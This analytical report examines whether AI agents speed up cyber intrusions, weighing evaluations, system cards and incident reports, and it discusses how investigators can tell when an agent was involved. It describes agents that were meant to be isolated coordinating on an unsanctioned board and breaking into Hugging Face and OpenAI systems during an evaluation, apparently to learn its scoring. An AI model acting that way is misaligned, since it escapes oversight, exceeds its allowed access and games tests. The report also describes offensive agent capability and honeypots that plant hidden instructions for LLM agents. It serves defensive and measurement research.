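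That was a reasonable point about cost in April 2026, but the argument about speed is weaker. An attacker can start several runs at once, so failed runs cost money but don't necessarily cause delay. Bowley also had no measured time for either the human or the model. AISI had only estimated the human's time, and Bowley assumed that Mythos Preview took about as long per run as Opus 4.6.

### Zero Energy

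*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range that AISI has since built, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route for the attacker. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 completed runs, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time, although AISI thinks more time or tokens might have helped. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do with them.

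The fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. Headlines such as Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gave that run's time, but the median cost was $168, more than three times as much. If time rises in proportion to cost, a typical run took nearly 18 hours, though the two may not be that closely related because a model can use tokens faster at some times than at others.

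Zero Energy is more relevant here than AISI intended because a setup mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than they should have had. They had no login credentials, but in AISI's view they effectively started like an attacker who already has a foothold. If solving the range required elevated privileges, the model gained them within 5 hours 18 minutes in its quickest run.

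That is only an upper limit, and a loose one, since GPT-6.2 Astra may have gained them long before the run ended.

Nobody has published a human time for Zero Energy either. Thesis9 criticises press coverage for comparing the model's five hours with the five months AISI needed to build the range, since building a test is a different job from passing it. For the next version, AISI plans separate tests for attackers who still have to break in and attackers who are already inside. Runs that begin inside would measure time from the foothold, which is the right starting event for this question.

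### The developers' system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes how the company tested the model and what risks it found, rates the model as Critical for cybersecurity, the top level of OpenAI's safety framework. A model can reach that level by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal. AISI believes its Zero Energy results support the rating.

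OpenAI's own automated tests are mostly narrower. ExploitBench, for instance, tests whether a model can write working exploits for 41 known flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. GPT-6 Astra got the full score even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. OpenAI warns that the score may be inflated because the model had memorized some of the flaws during training. But on flaws made public after its training data ended, it still succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens.

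An agent that uses fewer tokens probably takes less time. Under the Idaho time-to-compromise model, the time saved could be several days for an attacker who needs a new exploit, but would be zero for one who gains elevated privileges with a stolen password.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes outside testing in which the model found an unknown flaw in a widely used database system and developed an exploit that ran code with the rights of the database server process. An attacker could gain a foothold that way, but this result does not show how long the model would then need to go from those rights to an administrator's.

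Anthropic likewise reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on almost all its cyber tests, and the examples it names involve finding or exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview includes tests of whole intrusions. *Section 3*, an online summary of that card's cyber results, reports that the model completed a corporate network attack that would take a human expert an estimated ten hours or more. This is another estimate of human time given without the time the model took.

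### Professionals and agents on a university network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents look, with permission, for weaknesses in a university's live computer science network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, on a score that combined the difficulty and seriousness of the findings. It cost $18 or $59 an hour, depending on the models it used.

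The ARTEMIS results allow a rough comparison of speed. In ten hours, the better version of ARTEMIS made nine valid findings, while the professionals made between 3 and 13 each, with a median of 6.5. ARTEMIS therefore made about 1.4 times as many findings as the median professional, but fewer than the two who made 13, one of whom had studied the network beforehand. ARTEMIS usually took longer between findings than the professionals did.

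ARTEMIS worked its ten hours without a break, while the professionals could spread up to ten hours of active work over four days. A professional who did all the work on the last two afternoons would therefore finish days after an agent that found the same things at the same pace.

Two other agents finished much sooner: OpenAI's Codex in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours. Codex scored higher than only two of the professionals, even though its run was the shortest. It stopped early because it treated the task as complete after finding mostly superficial weaknesses.

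Lin and colleagues probably came closest to timing the step to elevated privileges. Every participant started with a student-level account, and every professional found at least one weakness that gave system or administrator-level access. The researchers also plotted when the valid findings came in.

However, submission times would make ARTEMIS look faster than it was, because it tended to submit findings immediately, while the best professionals were more likely to use a weakness to get further into the network first. Lin and colleagues also had too few cases for a meaningful statistical test, with only ten people and two ARTEMIS runs.

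### Under an hour in practice, nowhere on a real network

Earlier agents rarely got far enough for their speed to matter. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), four models, including Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo, could explore a network but in most runs could not reach the later stages of an attack.

Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Incalmo*, found much the same with newer models. They built 40 practice networks of 22 to 50 machines and counted an attack as successful if it reached at least one important machine or set of data. Their system, Incalmo, succeeded in 37 of the 40 networks, compared with 3 for the best earlier system. Incalmo's successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 each.

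These are among the few elapsed times for complete attacks, and they are impressively short. But in Incalmo the language model only chooses broad tasks, and specialised software carries them out. Some of the speed must come from that software, which a human attacker could use too. The times also cover only successful attacks on networks with known weaknesses, and Singer and colleagues compare Incalmo with other AI systems.

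Critics of such tests object that practice networks are too tidy. Lin and colleagues' study provides a good example. When they tried Incalmo on the university network, it stalled while still exploring and found nothing. The researchers blame its rigid plan of tasks. They used a different language model, but Singer and colleagues had found that the choice of model was not critical.

More recent models can find weaknesses in at least some real systems. In an authorised test on AISI's own live cloud systems, one model used less than £150 in tokens to find a five-step route by which an ordinary user could get at other users' work and data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. This is close to a test of privilege escalation, but the token cost doesn't show whether the model took an hour or a week.

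### Tests with defenders

The other common objection is that no human defenders try to stop the attacks. The Last Ones has no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy has automated controls but no security team. On the university network, the IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have stopped.

Times from undefended ranges probably underestimate real-world times, because an agent can be noisy there without consequence. On a defended network, it would have to work more carefully or risk losing its foothold. The size of the error is unknown and could differ between agents and people.

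Booz Allen, a consulting firm that sells cyber defences, tested 18 models on a live, defended company network. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) divides the intrusion into seven stages, with separate ones for the foothold and privilege escalation. One model never got in. Six stopped after initial access, one at the foothold and two after obtaining credentials. Four stopped after moving to other machines, and four gained control of the whole domain. No model stopped at privilege escalation.

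In Booz Allen's tests, Claude Mythos gained administrator-level control in every attempt when it started with something like a stolen employee password, and it was the only model to succeed without one. Booz Allen later added newer models and revised the rankings. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that the firm considers the ranking the wrong takeaway. Claude Sonnet got no further than initial access on its own, but it rivalled Mythos once Booz Allen connected it to software that supplied tools and memory.

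When Booz Allen used deception and other active defences designed against AI attackers, the attackers' success rate fell by more than 95%. The result supports the objection that success on a range without defenders may not carry over to a defended network, though the firm has a commercial interest in it. It is weaker evidence about speed, because the few attacks that still succeed could be slow ones that avoided the traps or quick ones that got through before the defence responded.

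Booz Allen's published scores reflect only how far the models got, but the firm may already have the data to measure their speed. It confirmed each stage from network traffic, security logs and a record of what the model did. Such records normally include timestamps, so the firm could probably calculate how long each model took to get from the foothold to elevated privileges.

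## What do documented agent-driven intrusions show about timing?

Real intrusions include the defenders and the waiting that practice networks leave out, but they aren't set up to be timed. The figures come from whichever organization had the logs, whether that was the company that ran the AI model, the firm the victim called in, or a cloud provider, and each chose its own start and end points. How to interpret each figure therefore depends on those points, who did the timing, and the basis for any comparison with people.

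### GTG-1002 and a cloud account taken in minutes

In the GTG-1002 campaign of September 2025, Claude Code carried out most of the attack on around thirty organisations. SOCRadar's *Rise of the AI-Driven Espionage Engine* reports that only a few of the attempts succeeded.

Anthropic has not published the time from foothold to elevated privileges for any victim of this campaign, or a human time for comparison. The case's best-known figures are the share of the work the AI did and the number of targets. Anthropic was in an unusually good position to time the campaign. An incident responder sees only the traces an intruder leaves on the victim's machines, while the company that runs the model can also see when each instruction arrived.

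Even with full logs, a typical time would be hard to state because the success rate was low. If fewer than half of the attempts reach elevated privileges, the median time across all attempts is undefined, because the middle attempt never reaches them. Anthropic could give a median for the successes alone, but it would rest on a few cases.

Early in 2026, the cloud security company Sysdig reported that an intruder who appeared to be using AI had gained administrator access to a cloud account within minutes. The reported interval closely matches the time from first foothold to elevated privileges, which incident reports rarely measure.

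Sysdig's case is only one intrusion, though, and intruders can often work quickly in cloud accounts. They can often gain rights by sending requests to the provider, without installing anything or moving between machines. Each request takes seconds, so most of the time goes on reading and deciding. An agent should save a lot of that time, but a person with a script that fits the account could also finish in minutes. The fastest intruder in CrowdStrike's 2025 data reached a second system in 27 seconds. To show that AI made the difference in Sysdig's case, someone would need the times of people who started with the same access to similar accounts.

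### The break-in at Hugging Face

Investigators usually have to infer that an intruder used an agent, but the intruders at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, are known to have been OpenAI's agents. They broke in during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. The evaluation group METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from each other, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

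These findings cover how many agents took part and why, but not how fast they acted. OpenAI presumably has a record of each agent's actions, so it should be possible to work out when the agents first got in and when they first gained elevated privileges.

Deciding what to compare that time with is harder. Suppose 700 agents each try a different way of gaining administrator rights, each attempt takes an hour, and one works. The time to elevated privileges is one hour, but the agents have done 700 hours of work. One person working at the same speed and trying the same methods in a random order would need about 350 hours on average, and so would look 350 times slower. The elapsed time matters most to a defender, but in judging whether agents are faster, it also matters that the gain came from the number of agents. A gang could get some of the same gain by hiring more people, although hiring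 700 would be difficult.

When agents share their work, it is also harder to tell when an intrusion began. According to OpenAI, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), on 19 July five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers. Measuring from when those five started would make the intrusion look faster than it was, because other agents had already done part of the work. Mandiant's cases in which one criminal group hands off to another raise the same problem.

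The agents also had no ransom to collect, no buyer to wait for and no reason to delay an attack until Friday night. METR thought their main motive was to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation. Their time from first foothold to elevated privileges might therefore be shorter than a criminal's for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Google's case: under six hours, but to what?

Google's threat analysts describe a criminal who used an AI coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of written instructions to plan, build and run a mass theft of login credentials in less than six hours. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that the campaign compromised thousands of third-party credentials. The agents searched for vulnerable systems and fixed problems as they came up.

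It isn't clear when the six hours began. The criminal first broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure and then ran the campaign from there. ITPro's opening sentence includes that break-in in the six hours, but its fuller description counts only the planning, building and running of the campaign. If the fuller description is right, the criminal could have spent days getting into the cloud infrastructure before the six hours began.

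The bigger difficulty is that the six-hour measurement ends when the criminal had a large number of other people's credentials but still had to use them. Some may have belonged to administrators and others to ordinary users. A stolen credential is at most a foothold in the network it opens, so for most of the victims these six hours came before the interval from foothold to elevated privileges.

The six hours also include work that the criminal needs to do only once. Suppose planning and building the tools took five hours and the theft took one. A second campaign with the same tools would take one hour, and the agents would appear to have become six times faster. A gang that bought ready-made tools would have avoided the five hours of preparation without using any AI.

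ITPro says that attacks of this scale and speed usually come from larger groups with more resources. That is plausible, and it suggests that agents let one person do the work of several. But ITPro doesn't give a time for those human groups to compare against.

### Unit 42's ten hours

Unit 42's case, from September 2026, is much closer to the kind of intrusion this question is about. A ransomware attacker got into a company through an internet-facing service and handed the rest to a set of agents. The account lists what happened in this order:

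1. The attacker broke in, and an agent mapped the internal systems.
2. Other agents collected passwords and access tokens that staff had left in the company's code.
3. The attacker used these to obtain master administrator credentials.
4. The attacker took keys to the company's cloud services from its software-building system and tried to plant backdoors there, which the company's controls on code changes prevented.
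5. The attacker used the stolen keys to run further work on the victim's own AI service.

The agents worked in parallel and shared notes in files. They used more than 50 ATT&CK techniques and, at the attacker's request, left behind an 80-page audit of the company's weaknesses. Part of the evidence that agents did the work is the attacker's statement during the ransom negotiations.

The timeline covers less than ten hours. It starts with the break-in, and its last event is the use of the victim's AI service, though Unit 42 doesn't say exactly where the measured period ends. Gaining administrator credentials is the third of five steps, and Unit 42 doesn't give a separate time for any of them.

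The timeline shows only that the attacker got from foothold to elevated privileges in less than ten hours. The attacker might have had administrator credentials after 40 minutes and spent the other nine hours on later steps. Or the agents might have searched the company's code for eight hours before they found anything useful, and then finished quickly. A defender who needs an hour to react would probably be too late in the first case and have plenty of time in the second.

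The human time in this comparison is an estimate, because nobody timed a red team at this company. Unit 42 judged that the impact was on the scale of a coordinated effort by several red teams, which would normally take people around two weeks. More importantly, the two weeks cover everything the agents did, including attacks on several layers of the company's defences and dozens of findings. A ransomware gang doesn't need most of that, only administrator rights and something to hold to ransom.

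The choice of comparison can therefore reverse the result. In 2015, Mandiant's red team took up to three days on average to obtain a domain administrator's credentials. An agent that needed 40 minutes would be 108 times as fast as a team that took three full days, and one that needed eight hours would be nine times as fast. But Kutscher writes that ransomware operators often seized administrative control within hours in 2025. If a gang took six hours, like the invented intruder in the accounting office, the 40-minute agent would be nine times as fast and the eight-hour agent would be slower. All of these results are consistent with "less than ten hours against two weeks".

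Sygnia's 72-hour case has the same gap, so the time to elevated privileges there could be almost anything up to three days.

The speed of the whole operation still matters. It took ten hours, which is less time than many companies need to call in outside help, and the attacker apparently used well-known techniques. The case is good evidence that one person with agents can do a great deal of work in a night, but weaker evidence of how soon that person gained administrator privileges.

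### Twenty-six groups and 1,100 commands

Other companies may have better data than they have published. Nicole (2026), in *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes*, reports an interview with CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers at the company's own conference. He said CrowdStrike had tracked about 26 "agentic adversaries" in the previous 30 days, more than in the year before that. One of them, a group CrowdStrike calls REVENANT SPIDER, used an agent during an intrusion.

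A count of groups measures how many intruders have adopted agents, not how fast they move, and it depends on how hard CrowdStrike looks for them. CrowdStrike already calculates breakout times, so it might be able to publish the average for the 26 groups that use agents separately from the average for the rest. The comparison would not be fully fair, since the 26 may be more skilled than other groups, but it would be more useful than a single average for everyone.

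Meyers also said that an agent working for a group called VAULT PANDA ran 1,100 commands in 58 minutes. That is about one every three seconds, which is too fast for a person to keep typing, reading and deciding for an hour.

An agent can run commands quickly without making progress quickly. A skilled person who runs one command every 30 seconds would run 116 in the same 58 minutes. If the agent needs nine or ten times as many commands to get to the same point, it is no faster. Meyers said his team watched the agent "learn in real time", which suggests that a fair number of the 1,100 commands were failed trials. Those failures may not matter to the intruder if failing has few consequences, but because of them the command rate doesn't measure how much time the agent saved.

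Nicole doesn't say what access the agent had at the start or end of the 58 minutes. Meyers contrasted such cases with the 29-minute average breakout time, saying he was now talking about an entire intrusion "in minutes from start to finish". The 58 minutes would be an upper limit on the time the agent took to gain elevated privileges if they covered an entire intrusion that included privilege escalation, but not if they covered only the exploration of a network.

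### ARTEX

Most of the official warnings of autumn 2026 are about ARTEX. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that a developer known as Autumn-27 released it in July 2026, saying it was for authorised security testing. Intruders were using it by August. The developer withdrew it on 8 October, but by then people had copied it more than 12,000 times, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026). In early November researchers could see more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet.

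ARTEX has no AI model of its own. The operator states a goal in ordinary language, and the software passes the work to agents running on whichever model the operator has connected. The FBI says attackers mostly connect cheap Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash family. Applying the controlled test results to ARTEX intrusions is therefore risky, because the most impressive results came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's strongest models. A cheaper model may answer faster but need more attempts, so it could take more or less time overall.

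By late November, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) had named six groups that had used ARTEX. Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) describes a financially motivated group, Storm-3358, that turned to the financial sector in October. The FBI also mentions attacks on South Korean financial institutions in which criminals stole personal information on about 67,000 people.

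According to that last article, the groups used ARTEX to speed up their existing network reconnaissance, attacks on credentials, and exploitation of web applications. Much of this work comes before the foothold. Intruders also explore networks and steal credentials after they get in, so some of the time saved could fall between the foothold and elevated privileges. But an intruder could benefit a lot from ARTEX and still take as long as before to gain administrator privileges.

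### Where "under three hours" comes from

The FBI states that some ARTEX intrusions went "from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours". Officials repeat this figure more often than any other, and the period it covers ends at elevated privileges.

Several official and press accounts contain this figure, but they appear to share a single source and so not to confirm it independently. That source is Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026), a report published on 21 October about a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 and considers aligned with the Chinese state. The next day, Antipov (2026) credited the figure to Microsoft's report in *Трёх часов хватило до захвата облака. Microsoft раскрыла операцию Storm-0940*, an article on a Russian security news site. According to the article, less than three hours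 passed in several confirmed cases between the choice of a target and privileged access to its cloud systems.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat bulletin* (2026), issued on 25 October, gives the same figure in nearly the same words and applies it to Storm-0940. The FBI's notice, issued on 13 November, cites the same source for both the three-hour figure and its account of a break-in at the software company ConnectWise. Microsoft had attributed that break-in to Storm-0940.

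Later accounts broadened the claim from several cases involving one group to "some intrusions" with ARTEX in general. By 1 December, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) was reporting that Canadian officials had themselves dealt with incidents that took less than three hours. These are probably the same cases, since the Canadian bulletin had given that figure for Storm-0940's campaign.

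Microsoft is a credible source for this timing because it runs the cloud services that the group attacked and keeps their logs. The starting time is less certain, because logs can show when an intruder first touched a target but not when the intruder chose it. Microsoft presumably inferred the choice from the first scan or login attempt. If the group had chosen its targets days earlier, the true time from choice to privileged access would be longer than three hours, but the time from first contact to privileged access would be the same.

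Because the clock starts before the foothold, the figure is an upper limit on the time from foothold to elevated privileges. Suppose the group picks a company at noon and has privileged access at 14:45. The foothold-to-privilege time is 45 minutes if the group got in at 14:00 and 2 hours 40 minutes if it got in at 12:05, but both would count as "under three hours". The three-hour limit is still tighter than the one from Unit 42's case.

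But this applies only to the several three-hour cases. Storm-0940 targeted hundreds of organisations, and accounts of the campaign omit how long it took in the others and how many it never got into. If the three-hour cases were the fastest of a few hundred attempts, they don't show the group's usual speed. Human intruders would also look impressive if judged by their fastest cases out of a large number.

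None of these accounts includes how long human attackers would have taken, either. In *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI* (Burke, 2026), Microsoft attributes the advantage to agents working on weekends and holidays and trying several routes at once, both good reasons to expect less waiting. The article also quotes Dustin Bolander, who runs a company that sells software for managing Microsoft 365, as saying that hackers with AI now move "1,000 times faster". He probably did not mean this as a measurement. If it applied to the three-hour cases, people would have needed up to 125 days to do the same thing, which is hard to reconcile with ransomware gangs taking control within hours in 2025.

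It may be better to compare one group's intrusions before and after it adopted agents. Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*, reports that Storm-0940 has been active since 2021, while its known use of ARTEX goes back only to September 2026. If Microsoft has logs of the group's earlier intrusions, it could compare how long the group took to get from first foothold to elevated privileges in each period.

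### The ConnectWise break-in

The best-documented part of Storm-0940's campaign shows how much an attacker's starting position can matter. ConnectWise sells software to firms that manage other companies' computers. Its Cloud Backup product had standing permission to connect to its customers' Microsoft 365 accounts. Storm-0940 obtained the product's credentials and used them to try to sign in to those customers' systems, without needing any employee's password or approval.

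In some of the customers' systems, the agents then explored, added their own credentials and changed privileged roles. Kapko quotes Microsoft's description of the product as "a compromised third-party application with high privileges". An intruder who signs in through such an application, or with an administrator's stolen password, may have elevated privileges from the start, with or without AI. If any of the three-hour cases began this way, their time from foothold to elevated privileges could be close to zero.

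According to the more detailed figures, the rate of 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute that headlines gave for the ConnectWise attack came from a different operation in the same campaign. From 10 to 14 October, just before the ConnectWise break-in, the group tried common passwords on 327 accounts at eight organisations. Kapko reports more than 151,000 failed attempts, with a peak of 2,900 per minute. The average over the four days was about 26 per minute. However, Kapko also reports that Microsoft itself linked the 2,900 rate to the group's attempts on the tenants (each organisation's own area in Microsoft's cloud) of more than 2,250 ConnectWise customers.

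According to Antipov, none of those attempts succeeded, so the campaign's most widely quoted speed comes from password guessing that never produced a foothold. Simple scripts have long guessed passwords quickly without AI.

The number of victims has also caused confusion because the FBI's notice exists in two versions. Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) carries the corrected version, which says the compromise led to attempted sign-ins to more than 2,250 tenants. The uncorrected version says it enabled access to them. The correction agrees with Microsoft, which counted attempts and did not disclose how many succeeded.

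Burke reports that the security firm Huntress saw sign-in activity from the attackers' servers across more than 1,000 tenants, and that more than 300 of the sign-ins appeared to succeed. Huntress warned that some of these sign-ins gave no access because the tenant didn't have the ConnectWise application. On these figures, at most roughly 30% of the tenants were open to the attackers, and the agents changed roles or credentials in only some of those.

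The group turned to ConnectWise on 15 October, and ConnectWise cut the compromised connections on 17 October. The agents therefore had about two days to go through more than 2,250 tenants, and the defenders had about as long to stop them. At an even pace, that would be about 47 tenants an hour, but each one could still have taken several hours if the agents worked on many at once. As in the example of thirty offices, a high rate can reflect scale rather than speed, though here the intruder needed only one key for all the tenants.

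### What the agencies add

The official warnings are useful evidence because the agencies see cases that never become public. CISA based its alert on incidents it had observed or responded to, involving ARTEX and similar frameworks such as Cairn and PentAGI. A CISA spokesperson would not tell Greig how many federal agencies were affected.

CISA explains greater speed and scale as intruders targeting more organisations and trying a greater variety of routes into them. Both are forms of scale, so the explanation doesn't cover how long one intrusion takes. For more detail, CISA refers readers to the FBI's notice and articles by Microsoft and Google, among other sources, which lead back to the figures above.

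CISA's point that the frameworks add no new techniques helps a little. If agents use the same techniques as people, investigators can time the same step in both kinds of intrusion, and agents are less likely to be reaching elevated privileges by a shortcut that people don't have. Any time they save should come mostly from doing familiar steps faster, waiting less between them, or trying several at once.

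The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security says in its November advisory that reconnaissance and exploitation that once took days or weeks can now take minutes. It cites its own ransomware guide and doesn't link the claim to a particular intrusion. Reconnaissance also happens largely before the foothold. In the same advisory, the centre says more cautiously that agents have "the potential to significantly reduce" the time an intrusion takes.

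The centre says in both publications that cyberattacks are not yet fully autonomous, because people still choose the targets, set the objectives and oversee the operation. This fits the Unit 42 case, in which the attacker made the important decisions. Most of these timings therefore probably include some human delay, so they don't show how fast agents would be if nobody had to approve anything.

Reports of newer incidents have so far added cases but no timing data. The Straits Times' *Canada detects AI-enabled cyber intrusion, may take public websites offline* (2026) reports unauthorised activity on Canada's government networks, apparently by hackers with AI-enabled tools. Greig reports that incident response firms told Reuters they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the past month than a year earlier. If agents made it easier to run attacks in large numbers, one would expect an increase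 of that size whether or not each intrusion became faster.

### The cases side by side

The last column gives the most that each published time allows one to conclude about the interval from foothold to elevated privileges.

| Case and source of the timing | Clock starts | Clock stops | Published time | Human comparison | Foothold-to-privilege time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 (Anthropic) | – | – | None for this interval | None timed | Unknown |
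| Cloud account (Sysdig) | Initial access | Administrator access | Minutes | None timed on a similar account | Minutes, in one case |
| Hugging Face (METR, OpenAI) | – | – | None in METR's main findings | None | Unknown, but OpenAI's records may show it |
| Credential theft (Google) | Planning of the campaign, or the first cloud break-in | Thousands of credentials stolen | Under 6 hours | Larger groups, with no time given | Unknown |
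| VAULT PANDA (CrowdStrike) | Unclear | Unclear, after 1,100 commands | 58 minutes | None for the same task | At most 58 minutes if this was the whole intrusion, otherwise unknown |
| Lone attacker (Sygnia) | Unclear | End of the attack | 72 hours | "Weeks", an estimate | Under 72 hours if the attacker escalated |
| Ransomware attack (Unit 42) | Break-in | Apparently the use of the victim's AI service | Under 10 hours | About two weeks, an estimate for several red teams | Under 10 hours |
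| Storm-0940 with ARTEX (Microsoft) | Choice of target | Privileged cloud access | Under 3 hours in several cases | None | Under 3 hours in those cases, possibly near zero |

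## Can investigators tell an agent-driven intrusion from a human-driven one?

To compare intrusions with and without agents, investigators first have to determine which ones involved an agent. The sources for the cases just described had very different grounds for concluding that an agent did the work. Anthropic runs the model that GTG-1002 used, while Unit 42 relied partly on what a criminal told it. If investigators misclassify many intrusions, the comparison will be wrong even if the timings are accurate.

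### From a provider's logs to speed alone

The most useful evidence shows whether a person or the AI chose each step. An AI provider's logs come closest, because they contain both the person's instructions and the model's actions. But a provider sees only the work that goes through its own model, so it may not know what the person did between sessions. Outsiders usually have to rely on the provider's account of how much the AI did.

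These logs also exist only if the attacker uses a model that a company hosts. Vehent (2026), in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models*, points out that this was true of nearly every celebrated case of a company shutting down malicious AI use since 2024. Attackers can also run open-weight models, which anyone can download, on their own machines, where no provider monitors them. Cases with provider logs therefore leave out attackers who run their own models, who may be faster or slower than the rest.

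Files from the attacker's own servers can be nearly as good. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike traced the attacks to one internet address and from there found folders the attacker had left open. The folders contained ARTEX settings and the attacker's Claude Code session histories. From these files, CrowdStrike could see that the attacker used ARTEX mainly to find weaknesses and break into particular services, and asked Claude for help finding Telegram groups that might buy the stolen data.

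Investigators get such files only when an attacker is careless, and the files may be incomplete. The files also reveal more about the tools than about the person using them. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), for example, does not name the attacker.

Traces of the attack itself are more common but harder to interpret. In its ransomware case, Unit 42 found signs of parallel calls to several AI models, structured notes that passed information between agents, and scripts that it judged with high confidence to be AI-generated. The notes are better evidence than the scripts, because a person can run a script that an AI wrote. In the South Korean intrusions, according to Vehent, no single request looked abnormal, and the attack was visible only as a pattern across many. Such a pattern shows that the attack was automated, but an ordinary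 script could also have produced it.

Many victims now run their own AI agents, which makes agent-driven intrusions harder to identify. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that AI agents on its customers' networks trigger 2.5 times as many threat-hunting leads as people do. Much of this activity is presumably legitimate, so signs of an agent on a network no longer point to an intruder.

The attacker knows better than anyone whether an agent did the work, but has reasons to lie, such as wanting to look more formidable in a ransom negotiation. The attacker's statement to Unit 42 is believable mainly because the traces are consistent with it.

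Speed alone is the weakest evidence of an agent, because people can be very fast. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) describes criminals who talked an employee of an American law firm into giving them remote access and tried to copy files out less than three minutes later. When a firewall blocked them, they switched to another route within ten seconds, while the agent in CrowdStrike's healthcare case took 29 seconds to change its approach. In another case, a group that gets in by phoning help desks copied the database of a company's Windows accounts within three hours of gaining access. CrowdStrike doesn't mention AI in its account of either intrusion.

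The table ranks the five kinds of evidence from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | Public case | What it shows best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI provider's logs | GTG-1002 (Anthropic) | What the person asked for and what the model did | Missing if attackers run their own models |
| Files from the attacker's servers | South Korean financial firms (CrowdStrike) | Which tools the attacker used, and for what | Available only if the attacker is careless |
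| Traces of the attack | Ransomware attack (Unit 42) | That software did much of the work | Scripts and the victim's own agents can look similar |
| Attacker's statement | The same ransomware attack | What the attacker says the AI did | The attacker may lie or exaggerate |
| Tempo alone | No clear case | That a person was probably not typing each command | Scripts and skilled people are fast too |

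### The circularity problem

Investigators can't find out whether agents are faster if they use speed to decide which intrusions involved agents. Suppose six agents and six people each break into an office network, and both groups take the same times to gain administrator rights: 10, 20, 40, 120, 240 and 480 minutes. The median for each group is 80 minutes. An investigator who doesn't know which intrusions were whose counts every one under an hour as agent-driven and the rest as human-driven. The median is then 20 minutes for the intrusions labeled agent-driven and 240 minutes for those labeled human-driven, even though the agents and people were equally fast.

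| | Median for agents | Median for people |
|---|---|---|
| True groups | 80 minutes | 80 minutes |
| Groups sorted by speed | 20 minutes | 240 minutes |

Half of the labels are now wrong, because three fast people are labelled as agents and three slow agents as people. This makes agents look 12 times as fast as people, although there is no difference in speed.

Labeling errors unrelated to speed instead shrink the measured difference between agents and people. Suppose ten agents take one hour each and ten people take six hours each, and the investigator mislabels two of each at random. The supposed agents then average two hours and the supposed people five, so a sixfold difference shrinks to 2.5-fold. Bad labels can therefore hide a real difference or create a false one, depending on why they are wrong.

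Even with better evidence, a milder form of the problem can remain. If investigators search for signs of AI only when an intrusion was surprisingly quick, they'll miss slow agents, such as one that waits all night for its operator's approval. To avoid this, they would have to look just as hard for AI in slow intrusions.

Command rate is a somewhat better clue than the length of the intrusion, because command rate doesn't directly measure the time to elevated privileges. But even a rate like VAULT PANDA's could come from a script. Fast commands and fast intrusions also probably go together, so sorting intrusions by command rate would still bias the results toward finding that agents are fast.

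### Decoy servers

Researchers have tried to get around this by asking intruders to do something that requires reading text. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes an experiment in which the research group Palisade Research put deliberately vulnerable decoy servers on the internet at ten addresses in various countries. The servers' messages contained hidden instructions for any language model that read them.

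The test sorted visitors into ordinary bots, AI agents and people. An ordinary bot can't understand the instruction, so a visitor that followed it was presumably an agent or a person. Response time then separated agents from people. In Palisade's own trials, agents running on GPT-4o typically answered within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type.

In about three months, the servers recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight potential agents, or about one per million. If even one in a million attempts came from a curious person who followed the instruction, that would produce about eight detections without any agents.

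At least one of the eight may well have been a person. In that session, the visitor followed the instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands, which Reworr and Volkov consider more typical of a human, though they couldn't rule out a slow agent. In another session, the visitor passed both parts of the test, with a median response time of 1.7 seconds.

Speed alone would not have separated agents from ordinary bots here, since most of the bots also responded in under 1.7 seconds. Without the hidden instruction, nearly all of the eight million attempts could have looked like the work of agents.

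The count could also be too low, because an agent that ignored the instruction would have looked like an ordinary bot, and the test was not designed to find people who use AI only for particular tasks. The decoys also covered only one kind of publicly accessible login service, so the results are weak evidence about attacks on well-protected companies. The results predate ARTEX and the other agentic frameworks of 2026, so the rate of one in a million describes an earlier period.

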